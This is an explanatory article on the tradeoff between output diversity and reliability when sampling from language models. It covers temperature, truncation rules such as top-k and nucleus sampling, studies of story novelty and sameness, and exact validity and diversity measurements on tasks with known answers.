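# The tradeoff between diversity and reliability when sampling from generative models

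## How outputs are drawn from a generative model, and what diversity and reliability mean

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples and then produces new text, images or other data of the same kind. Most such models compute probabilities and draw from them at random, so the same request can produce a different result each time. This is called sampling, and whoever runs the model can often adjust how much the results vary. At the lowest setting, the model returns nearly the same answer every time. As the variation increases, usually more of the answers are wrong or incoherent. The tradeoff between diversity and reliability concerns how much correctness a model loses for a given gain in variety, and whether it has to lose any.

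### From scores to a token

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes one number per token, the *logit*, which is higher for tokens that fit better as the next piece. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total:

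pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Every token has a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one.

The next token still has to be chosen. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) splits this choice into two operations that most accounts treat as one, first reshaping the probabilities and then drawing a token. The draw can be pictured as a line from 0 to 1 cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. A computer picks a random point on the line, with every point equally likely, and the token whose piece contains that point is the next token. Only the lengths of the pieces carry information about language. The new token is then added to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats.

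### Temperature

The best-known way to reshape the probabilities is to divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the probabilities become their square roots, 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, which rescale to about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares rescale to about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004. The top token was originally 16 times as likely as the bottom one, but is 4 times as likely at T = 2 and 256 times as likely at T = 0.5. The ranking never changes. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

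A three-token example understates the effect of high temperature, because a real vocabulary has a very long tail. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 1.5 the tail's share rises from 1% to about half, and at T = 2 to about 91%. Real tails are not flat, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but the mechanism is the same: each bad token gains only a little probability, and the gains add up over thousands of tokens. *Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in text diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of going left to right. In these models too, a high temperature raises the probability of every noisy token along with that of the useful alternatives.

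### Greedy decoding and truncation

*Greedy decoding* avoids the tail by taking the most probable token at every step instead of drawing at random. It is deterministic, and it works badly on open-ended text. The output is flat and tends to fall into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Greedy decoding is also not guaranteed to find the most probable text as a whole, since the best token now may lead to a poor continuation. Text made only of top choices is not typical of the model either. If the top token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, random sampling would pick it all ten times only about once in 2,900 tries.

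Drawing from the unchanged probabilities can make outputs unreliable. Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail of implausible tokens holds 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of drawing at least one of them is then about 78% over 50 tokens and almost 100% over 500. One such token can derail the text that follows, because the model conditions later tokens on it.

The usual remedy is *truncation*, which discards the improbable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest before drawing. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, but k is fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies. For example, "The capital of France is" has hardly more than one sensible continuation, so a k of 40 also keeps 39 other tokens. "The story begins with" may have hundreds, most of which the same k discards.

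*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced *top-p* or *nucleus* sampling, which lets the number of tokens kept vary. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example above with p = 0.9, the first token alone (0.80) is not enough but the first two (0.95) are, so the third is dropped. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, as is conventional, the first two tokens add up to only 0.85, so the third is kept. A value of p that is safe at one temperature may therefore not be safe at another.

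Holtzman and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and is very small by today's standards. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each rule and compared them with human text. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step, so text to which the model assigns high probability scores low. *Self-BLEU* measures how many word sequences a passage shares with the other passages, so a lower score means more diversity. *Repetition* is the share of passages that end in a loop. *HUSE* combines quality and diversity in one score. A classifier labels text as human or machine using the model's probabilities and human ratings, and a higher score means that the classifier makes more errors.

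| Rule | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Unchanged probabilities | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

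Greedy decoding produces text that is much more predictable than human text, while unmodified sampling produces text that is less predictable. Nucleus sampling has the best combined score (HUSE), but only slightly better than top-k sampling with a very large k. Both scores depend on a workaround. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero, which drove the raw scores to nearly zero, so the researchers mixed the original distribution back in with a weight of one tenth before scoring.

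For some time, people knew only from experience that cutting the tail helps. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language. This modest guarantee rules out tokens that could never occur at that point in the text, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting sentence is true. Later rules set the cutoff differently, and one of them, min-p, is disputed.

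Users can no longer change these settings on the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google ignores all three starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and later models will return an error if a request includes them. People who run openly published models on their own machines still have full control over these settings.

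### Diversity, novelty, quality and validity

Four terms with similar everyday meanings need to be distinguished. *Diversity* is a property of a set of outputs, and measures how much the outputs for one prompt differ from one another. *Novelty* is how much a single output differs from what already exists. A model that recites a different famous poem each time is diverse but not novel. *Quality* is a matter of degree. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of stories into cohesion (whether the sentences connect) and coherence (whether a reader can follow the meaning). They also look for typicality, meaning that the text is recognizably a story. *Validity* is the probability that an output meets the requirements of its task, such as being true or passing a set of tests.

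The fastest measures of diversity, such as Self-BLEU, count the n-grams (runs of n words) that outputs share. They miss paraphrase, so two outputs that make the same point in different words are scored as diverse. Embedding distance is meant to account for paraphrase. A second model turns each output into a list of numbers, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the score is the average distance between outputs.

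A third approach sorts the outputs into distinct answers and measures how evenly they are spread. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) groups outputs that mean the same and computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the outputs. Entropy is zero when every output falls in one group. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of answers. Ten outputs split five and five between two answers give exactly 2, while a nine-to-one split gives about 1.4. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the idea to outputs that are partly alike. The score is computed from the similarity of every pair and ranges from 1, when all K outputs are identical, to K, when none resembles another. Errors in the similarity measure carry over to the score, so when a Vendi score and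 an average distance use the same embeddings, as in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), their agreement does not independently confirm either result.

A measure of diversity can also ignore differences that don't matter to a user. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses one such measure, among others, from the benchmark NoveltyBench. A classifier trained on human annotations identifies which outputs are functionally equivalent, and the score is the number of outputs when equivalent ones are counted once.

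To measure quality, researchers ask people to rate the outputs or use a judge model, a language model that grades them. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect (Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 ratings for each of 200 texts per sampling rule), and a judge model has its own biases. Validity is easier to measure when a program can check the answer.

Any diversity measure can mislead without a measure of quality, because nonsense is very diverse. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) tests text diffusion models with GPT-4o as the judge. At high temperature, several methods became much more diverse, but their quality fell substantially. One precaution is to measure diversity only among outputs that work. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* does this for code by comparing the structure of only those programs that pass their tests.

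### Two kinds of predictability

An output can be "predictable" in the sense that an observer can guess exactly what it will be, or in the sense that the observer can be confident it will be correct. The question of the tradeoff depends on distinguishing the two. For example, a generator asked for a prime number below 100 has 25 correct answers. If it picks among them with equal chance, an observer will guess the output 4% of the time but can be certain that it will be prime. If it always returns 91, the observer can guess the output every time, but the answer is always wrong, since 91 is 7 times 13. A generator that picks evenly from all the numbers from 1 to 100 is less predictable than the first in both senses, because the observer guesses the output 1% of the time and the answer is prime 25% of the time.

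Reliability here means that a user can predict an output's quality, which is different from being able to guess its content. Neither implies the other, as a generator of random primes shows: its outputs are hard to guess but always prime. Lowering the temperature always makes content more predictable, but it makes quality more predictable only if the answers that gain probability are good ones.

A model's more probable outputs are often the correct ones, which is why the tradeoff shows up in practice. But Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability in a language model means an output is typical, not that it is correct, because nothing in the training objective refers to the world. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, suppose the first two tokens are correct answers and the third is wrong. Validity is then 99.6% at T = 0.5, 95% at T = 1 and 85% at T = 2.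 If the 0.80 token is the only wrong one, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 improves validity from 20% to 41%. The tradeoff therefore depends on the model ranking good answers above bad ones, not on the formula alone, and it is less regular when that ranking is less consistent.

### The frontier

The tradeoff can be shown on a graph with diversity on the horizontal axis and validity on the vertical axis. Each setting of a sampling method is a point, and varying the temperature traces a curve that usually slopes down to the right, so gaining diversity usually means losing validity. In the case where only the 0.05 token is wrong, the curve passes through an effective number of 1.2 answers at 99.6% validity, 1.85 at 95% and 2.6 at 85%.

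Setting T = 2 and keeping only the top two tokens gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30. The effective number is again 1.85, but validity is 100% instead of 95%, so this point lies above the old curve. A method shifts the tradeoff outward if its whole curve lies above another method's. The *frontier* is the best validity that any available method can reach at each level of diversity. The improvement in this example depends on the wrong answer being the least likely one. If the 0.15 token had been wrong, the same setting would have made 30% of the answers wrong, compared with 15% for plain sampling at T = 1.

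Comparisons between methods therefore need to hold either diversity or reliability fixed. A method that looks more diverse at its default setting may just be at a different point on the same tradeoff curve. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, compare truncation rules by the diversity they allow and the risk they run at each decoding step. They tune the rules to equal average risk and then compare recall, their measure of diversity. On GPT2-XL, at an average risk of 5 on their scale, recall was 0.290 for top-k, 0.240 for nucleus sampling and 0.339 for a newer adaptive rule. The risk of nucleus sampling also varied more than that of top-k, with a standard error of 2.13 against 0.61. The order of the methods depends on what is measured, which can explain why these results differ from the 2019 ranking. Holtzman and colleagues scored whole passages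 at chosen settings, whereas Zhou and colleagues scored single steps at settings matched for risk.

The two axes go by several names. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses precision for fidelity and recall for diversity. *Control the Temperature* (2025) reduces the quality–diversity plot to one number, the area under the curve. This makes methods easy to rank, but it hides cases where two curves cross, so that one method is better when reliability matters more and the other when diversity does.

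### Sampling as a small case of creativity

Peeperkorn and colleagues use a common definition from creativity research, by which a thing is creative if it is both novel and useful. These two requirements conflict because whatever departs from the familiar also departs from what is known to work. People face this conflict when they fund research or hire an unconventional designer, but it is very hard to study in those settings because nobody can rerun the same designer a thousand times with slightly more daring. Researchers can come close to this with a language model by keeping the prompt and model fixed, changing one sampling parameter, and measuring how variety and errors change.

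Training fixes the model's parameters, and sampling does not change them. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature does not change what the model has learned, only how aggressively decoding explores the existing distribution. Even the strangest output already had some probability before the temperature was changed.

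Separate answers to the same prompt are also independent. Within one text, each token depends on the tokens before it, but the random numbers used to draw the tokens are independent of one another, and each new answer starts from the same probabilities as the first. Ten failed samples therefore leave the eleventh as likely to fail as before. If someone adds the failures to the prompt, the model uses the same parameters to compute a new distribution, and the next sample is drawn from it.

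## Stories and problems at rising temperature

Many people raise the temperature for a poem and lower it for a tax question because they expect higher settings to make a model more creative. If that is right, readers should find texts from higher settings more novel and about as good. Researchers have tested this by having people or judge models grade texts that one model wrote at different settings.

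### Early ratings and the likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) ran the first large comparison in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to write 30-token continuations of 48 openings, each 20 words long. They sampled with temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and a method of their own, each at five settings. Crowdworkers saw five continuations of the same opening side by side and gave each a label from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Crowdworkers often disagreed about the labels, so the researchers used only how each text's label compared with the others. A text scored +1 against one it beat, −1 against one that beat it and 0 for a tie. Nearly 10,000 texts yielded more than 38,000 comparisons.

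Quality fell as entropy rose under every sampling rule. Sampling from the model's unchanged probabilities, which is temperature 1 and the highest the study tried, gave the most variety and the worst ratings. Nucleus sampling beat top-k, and top-k beat temperature sampling, but only at low entropy. At high entropy the three did about equally well. These results are averages, and the raters often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa was only about 0.2, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

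Making text less varied and more probable improves it only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues had people rate 100 continuations spread over the whole range of probability. Ratings rose with probability up to a turning point, at a log-probability of about −58 (an average of roughly 14% per token over 30 tokens), and then fell. Texts far beyond it tended to be repetitive. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then copied out the opening again. The researchers call this the *likelihood trap*. Methods that search for the most probable text run into it, but random sampling rarely does, because fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples fell past the turning point.

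Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it is not the same as favoring the more probable whole texts. Suppose a model can write four two-word texts. Two start with A and have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and two start with B and have probabilities of 0.25 each. A and B are equally likely as first words, so no temperature setting can make one more likely than the other. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts would square the four probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, making A the first word 58% of the time.

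The fourth method in the study discarded everything past the turning point, then applied temperature to whole texts. It did worse than all the others. In a follow-up, raters compared pairs of texts that had the same overall probability under the model. They clearly preferred texts drawn token by token at T = 0.7 to texts drawn from the unchanged probabilities, so overall probability can't explain the preference. A text in which every word is fairly plausible seems to read better than one that offsets a very odd word with several very safe ones, though the researchers offer this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis.

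### Is temperature the creativity parameter?

Thirty tokens are too few for a story, and Zhang and colleagues asked only about quality. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the creativity claim in 2024. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly published chat model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people each read the greedy story as a baseline, then rated five of 31 other stories on five-point scales. They rated novelty and typicality relative to the baseline, and cohesion and coherence for each story on its own.

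Novelty rose by 0.31 points for each unit of temperature, and the difficulty of following the story rose by 0.24. Across the full temperature range, novelty therefore rose by about 0.6 points and coherence fell by about 0.5. Both effects were only just statistically significant. Typicality and cohesion showed no reliable change.

Peeperkorn and colleagues describe temperature's link with novelty as weak and its link with incoherence as moderate. They base this on the share of variation in ratings that their statistical model explained, which was 39% for novelty and 65% for coherence. But those shares include differences between participants as well as the effect of temperature, and the slope with temperature is a little steeper for novelty. The data fit two small effects of similar size better than a large loss of coherence for a small gain in novelty. Most of the stories also stayed readable,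 with an average difficulty of 2.13, where 1 means very easy to follow.

The damage was so mild partly because the researchers kept only the 50 most probable tokens at every step, which removed the long tail of unlikely ones. The experiment also used only one prompt, and "novel" meant different from one particular story.

The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far each was from the baseline in wording and in embedding distance. The ranges for different temperatures overlapped heavily. Stories generated at T = 2 were not much further from the baseline than those generated at lower temperatures, but a small batch at T = 2 was more likely to include an unusual one. Raising the temperature is therefore some help to a writer who wants five ideas, but temperature is far from being a creativity parameter.

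### Originality and quality in one score

A reader can call a story novel without knowing that the model copied it from its training data. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a paper also known as *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, avoided this problem by using models whose training data are public. They define originality as the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in that data, for runs of four, five and six. For quality, GPT-4o gives each text a grade from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

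novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality is low when either is low. Gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

The researchers ran OLMo-7B, a base model, on 250 prompts from each of three tasks: finishing a simple children's story, writing one line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with a list of household objects. Each prompt included five worked examples. The table gives the results for runs of five.

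| Temperature | Story quality | Story novelty | Poem quality | Poem novelty | Problem quality | Problem novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.403 | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.176 | 0.454 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.477 | 0.394 | 0.258 | 0.458 | 0.434 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.287 | 0.370 |

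Novelty rises with temperature, peaks and then falls, which is an inverted U, although Padmakumar and colleagues call it U-shaped. For stories, the originality of the text kept rising, from 0.298 at the lowest temperature to 0.549 at the highest, while quality collapsed after T = 1.

The best temperature depends on the task and the length of the runs. Stories peaked at 1 and poems at 1.5, while problems did about equally well at 0.75 and 1. With runs of four, stories peaked at 1.5, and the poems' score was still rising at T = 2. Advice such as "use 1.2 for creative work" is therefore poorly supported, at least for this model.

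The lowest temperature did not give the highest quality in any of the three tasks. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the quality of the model's poems from 0.394 to 0.237 and halved their novelty, so there was no tradeoff between the two in that range. The likelihood trap would predict something like this, though the cause may be different here.

Changing the model raised novelty much more than changing the temperature. OLMo-7B-Instruct, which is the base model after further training on example answers and preferences, reached a novelty of 0.547 on stories, 0.594 on poems and 0.560 on problems at T = 1. It scored higher on every task than the base model did at its best temperature, with the largest gain on poems, and both quality and originality improved.

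Like other n-gram measures, the originality score does not detect paraphrase, so a reworded training text counts as original. The judge's grades correlate only moderately with human grades, at 0.53 to 0.62, while two human graders' grades correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.78.

### Problems that an answer can fail

A solution to a practical problem can fail, unlike a story, which can be odd and still be a story. One of the problems is how to stop diving goggles from fogging up when the soap bottle is empty, and a solution that relied on the soap got 1 point out of 5. The quality column for problems is therefore the closest these studies come to measuring accuracy, although a judge assigns the grades and many different solutions can earn full marks.

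That grade changed little between T = 0.75 and T = 1, then fell by more than a third by T = 2. Over the same range, grades fell even more for stories and least for the one-line poems. Length is a plausible reason, because each extra token is another chance for an error.

When a problem has exactly one right answer, the effect of temperature depends on how often the model ranks that answer first. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a single wrong answer 0.3 on easy problems, and the reverse on hard ones. If three quarters of the problems are easy, greedy decoding gets 75% right, sampling at T = 1 gets 60%, and sampling at T = 2 gets 55%.

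If the two kinds are equally common, all three settings get exactly 50% right, so average accuracy alone would show no effect of temperature. The difference would still matter a lot to a user. With greedy decoding, the model always solves the easy problems and always fails the hard ones, so the user can learn which ones to trust it with. At T = 2, it fails 40% of the easy problems, and which ones it fails changes from run to run. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a higher temperature is harmless, unless the testers also asked each question several times.

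### The same story again

Padmakumar and colleagues score each text separately, so a model could score well on every text and still write nearly the same story for everyone who asks, since that story may contain no phrases from the training data. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) examines whether models repeat themselves in this way.

They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories and others write them. For each prompt they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that one author was unlikely to have read the other's story. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, three open models of about 30 billion parameters, and three training stages of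 the much smaller OLMo 3 7B.

Judges read a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and picked the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. They were instructed to compare theme, course of events and outcome, and to ignore style, setting and names; they were not asked to rate creativity. Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed 86% of the time. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates came from a person and a different model, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they still picked the model's story over the other human story 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such triplets.

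Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 reduce each story in the full set of 53,240 triplets to its theme, events and outcome, then compared the embeddings of these summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. The main measure, self-similarity, is how often a second story from the same writer is judged closer to the first than a story from someone else is. Most of the large models scored between 80% and 90%. Human authors, taken together as one writer, scored 31%. Because each judgment is relative to the other candidate, a score of 90% does not mean that two stories are 90% alike.

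A person's story will be closer to a model's than to another person's if the models write something like the average story. Similarly, two people standing on opposite sides of a circle are a full diameter apart, but each is only half that distance from someone in the middle. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results this way for the most capable models, whose stories individually approximate human ones but don't vary as much as human stories do.

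They then tried to restore variety by raising the temperature. They sampled from the three OLMo 3 7B stages at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1, combined with four values of top-p, and scored the results with a small model they had trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments. This third judge was less accurate, agreeing with people 77% of the time. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature made a clear difference only for the earliest stage, which had learned from example answers but had not yet undergone preference training. Its self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, but its stories were still rarely closer to a human story than to another model's.

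Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that adjusting the temperature doesn't fix the sameness of stories. Their test supports this for one small family of models and for temperatures up to 1, the setting that leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. They didn't vary the temperature of the larger models or test any model above 1. The test does show that a model can have very little variety at T = 1 after preference training, so a user who raises the temperature to 1 only gets back the narrow distribution that training produced.

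Asking models for something different did not work well either. The models in each group took turns, and each one saw all the earlier stories for the prompt and was asked to make the next one as different as possible. Self-similarity went down, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories. Padmakumar and colleagues had tried a stricter version on OLMo-7B-Instruct, in which GPT-4o listed the ideas in each answer and the next prompt banned them. On stories, this raised novelty by only 0.011 for runs of five and lowered quality from 0.852 to 0.738. On the practical problems, both fell.

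### The dial disappears

While researchers were finding that temperature did less than people had hoped, companies were removing the setting. Anthropic did this in steps. In its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to set either temperature or top-p, because a request with both would fail. AI Beat (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 went further in April 2026, returning an error instead of a warning for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k.

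Some software broke as a result. The code editor Cursor was still sending a temperature to a model that no longer accepted one, according to a reply on its behalf in a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, chose to ignore the three settings for Opus 4.7. Its users get no error, but the settings have no effect, so someone who runs an experiment through such a service could record a temperature that the model never used.

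Anthropic kept the restriction for Claude Opus 5 and its newest models, and OpenAI has a similar one. The sampling entry in Anthropic's current migration guide gives no reason for Anthropic's restriction. Developers can still set the *effort* level, which controls how deeply a Claude model thinks before it answers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes it as the remaining control over how much effort goes into a response. It can't replace temperature, because it doesn't set how widely answers to the same request differ. Anyone who wants more variety from these models has to use the prompt or compare several answers, and researchers who want to repeat the temperature experiments need models that still accept the setting.

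## Random digits and US states: measuring the tradeoff where every valid answer is known

When a model is asked for a random digit or a US state, every valid answer is known in advance, so researchers can compute exactly how much probability the model gives to valid answers and how evenly it spreads that probability among them. Studies of stories, by contrast, depend on people or judge models to decide which texts are good enough. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) made these exact measurements in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and traced the tradeoff to the probabilities of individual tokens. They studied 14 language models, using simple tasks like these and a labeling method for open-ended tasks.

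Chat models are bad at picking at random. When asked to name a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered Valparaíso, Chile. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that another model returned 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a uniform random integer from 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. These answers are all valid, so the model is reliable on this task but hardly diverse.

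### Validity and diversity as exact numbers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues define both quantities for complete answers. Let V be the set of valid answers to a prompt. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to that set:

Val = Σ p(y), summed over every answer y in V

For diversity, they leave out the invalid answers, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy H of the result. They then divide the effective number of answers, exp(H), by the number of valid answers:

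Div = exp(H) / |V|

Both quantities are at most 1. A model that names only Texas and Ohio, each half the time, has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 2/50, or 0.04.

This definition treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is right for a random state but a strong assumption for stories, since few users want every acceptable story equally often. The definition also ignores how often the model fails to give a valid answer, so diversity can rise while the chance of getting any particular rare answer falls.

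A token is valid if at least one valid answer can follow from it. If tokens were whole words, "New" would be a valid first token for a US state and "Old" would not. A model has *order calibration* if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. "New" leads to four states, so it should have a probability of 8%, while "Texas" should have 2%. Shape calibration is stricter because it requires every invalid token to have a probability of zero. Both terms differ from the more common meaning of calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

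### Why temperature feeds the tail

Suppose one valid token has a probability of 0.90, nine other valid tokens have 0.01 each, and 10,000 invalid tokens have 0.000001 each. The invalid tokens have a total probability of 1%. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Common valid token | Each rare valid token | All invalid tokens | Effective number of valid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
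| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 76% | 1.8% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 52% | 2.1% | 29% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.8% | 84% | 5.8 |

As the temperature rises, the rare valid tokens at first become more likely, but never much above 2% each, compared with 10% for an even choice. At T = 2 they are less likely than they were at the start, because taking square roots makes a rare valid token's 0.01 ten times larger but an invalid token's 0.000001 a thousand times larger. The last column keeps rising only because it leaves out the invalid tokens.

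On their project website, Banayeeanzade and colleagues give the same explanation for real models, in which invalid tokens vastly outnumber valid ones. When they sorted next-token logits from several tasks, the logits fell in a straight line over the first ranks and then much more slowly. Probability therefore drops by a roughly constant factor from one token to the next over the first ranks, and a long, heavy tail follows.

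In the invented example, keeping only the top ten tokens removes the tail, and a very high temperature then makes those ten almost equally likely. This works only if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones and the cutoff falls exactly between them at every step.

### Good tokens ranked below bad ones

Suppose instead that the eight most probable tokens are, in order, valid, valid, invalid, valid, invalid, invalid, valid and invalid, and that each valid token leads to the same number of valid answers. *Precision* is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid answers that remain reachable. Keeping the top two tokens gives 100% precision and 50% recall. Keeping four gives 75% for both, and keeping seven gives 100% recall but only 57% precision. No cutoff gives 100% for both. Finlayson and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that no threshold can remove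 a bad token while keeping a less probable good one.

To find out how often this happens in open-ended writing, Banayeeanzade and colleagues labeled tokens as valid or invalid. They forced the model to use each candidate token in turn, let it complete the text greedily, and had a judge model grade the result from 1 to 10 on grammar, meaning and overall quality. They set the threshold for validity at 9 on all three scores.

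One of the stories begins with "In". The most probable next token, "2045", led to a story about the last library, and that story scored 10. The token at rank 43, "edible", turned the opening word into "Inedible", and the story scored 8. At rank 208, "eeded" produced the nonword "Ineeded" and a score of 7. But "Darth", at rank 35,007, and "cartoons", at rank 42,273, both led to stories that scored 10. A top-k cutoff large enough to include those two would also include thousands of bad tokens. The strict threshold matters here, because a story that scores 8 is often perfectly readable.

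The researchers extended the method to three consecutive tokens by building a tree. At each branching point, they took every tenth token among the 1,000 most probable, which gave 100 candidates per step and a million branches in total. They did this ten times, with random prompts from NoveltyBench and random starting points, and tried every possible cutoff at every branching point. Even with the best cutoffs, higher precision meant lower recall, and this tradeoff got worse with each successive token.

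The labeling may account for part of this decline. A token counts as valid if any branch containing it is valid, and a first-step token has up to 10,000 branches below it, while a third-step token has only one completion. In a separate check, replacing the greedy completion with ten random ones barely changed the results, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Errors by the judge could also make a well-ordered list look mixed. Its labels matched human labels on 81 of 100 texts. If the other 19 were random mistakes, the researchers would find some "invalid" tokens near the top of even a list that began with only valid ones. But they also found correct and incorrect programs mixed throughout the probability ranking for a coding problem, where validity doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

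Model size made little difference. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models, the overall tradeoff between precision and recall improved slightly with size, but recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and did not rise steadily. Each result averages only three prompts and positions, so small differences between models mean little.

*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* also reports small gains from model size, using Wikipedia instead of a judge. The researchers built a tree from the sentences of about 6.5 million articles and counted a next word as reasonable if some sentence in the tree continued that way. With top-k sampling at the lowest of three risk levels, recall was 0.228 for Llama 3 8B and 0.230 for Llama 3 70B. They compared the number of tokens a rule keeps with the smallest number that would include every reasonable word, deliberately leaving out order errors,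 in which bad tokens are ranked among the reasonable ones.

### What an oracle filter recovers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether valid tokens far down the list lead to different texts than the top tokens do. For the first two tokens, they used an *oracle filter*, which samples only from tokens that the judge has labeled valid, and then they let the model continue normally. For each ordinary rule, they tried many temperatures and settings and reported the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8. One of these rules was min-p, which sets its cutoff relative to the probability of the top token. The table gives averages with their spread.

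| Rule | Embedding distance (higher is more diverse) | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| No truncation | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

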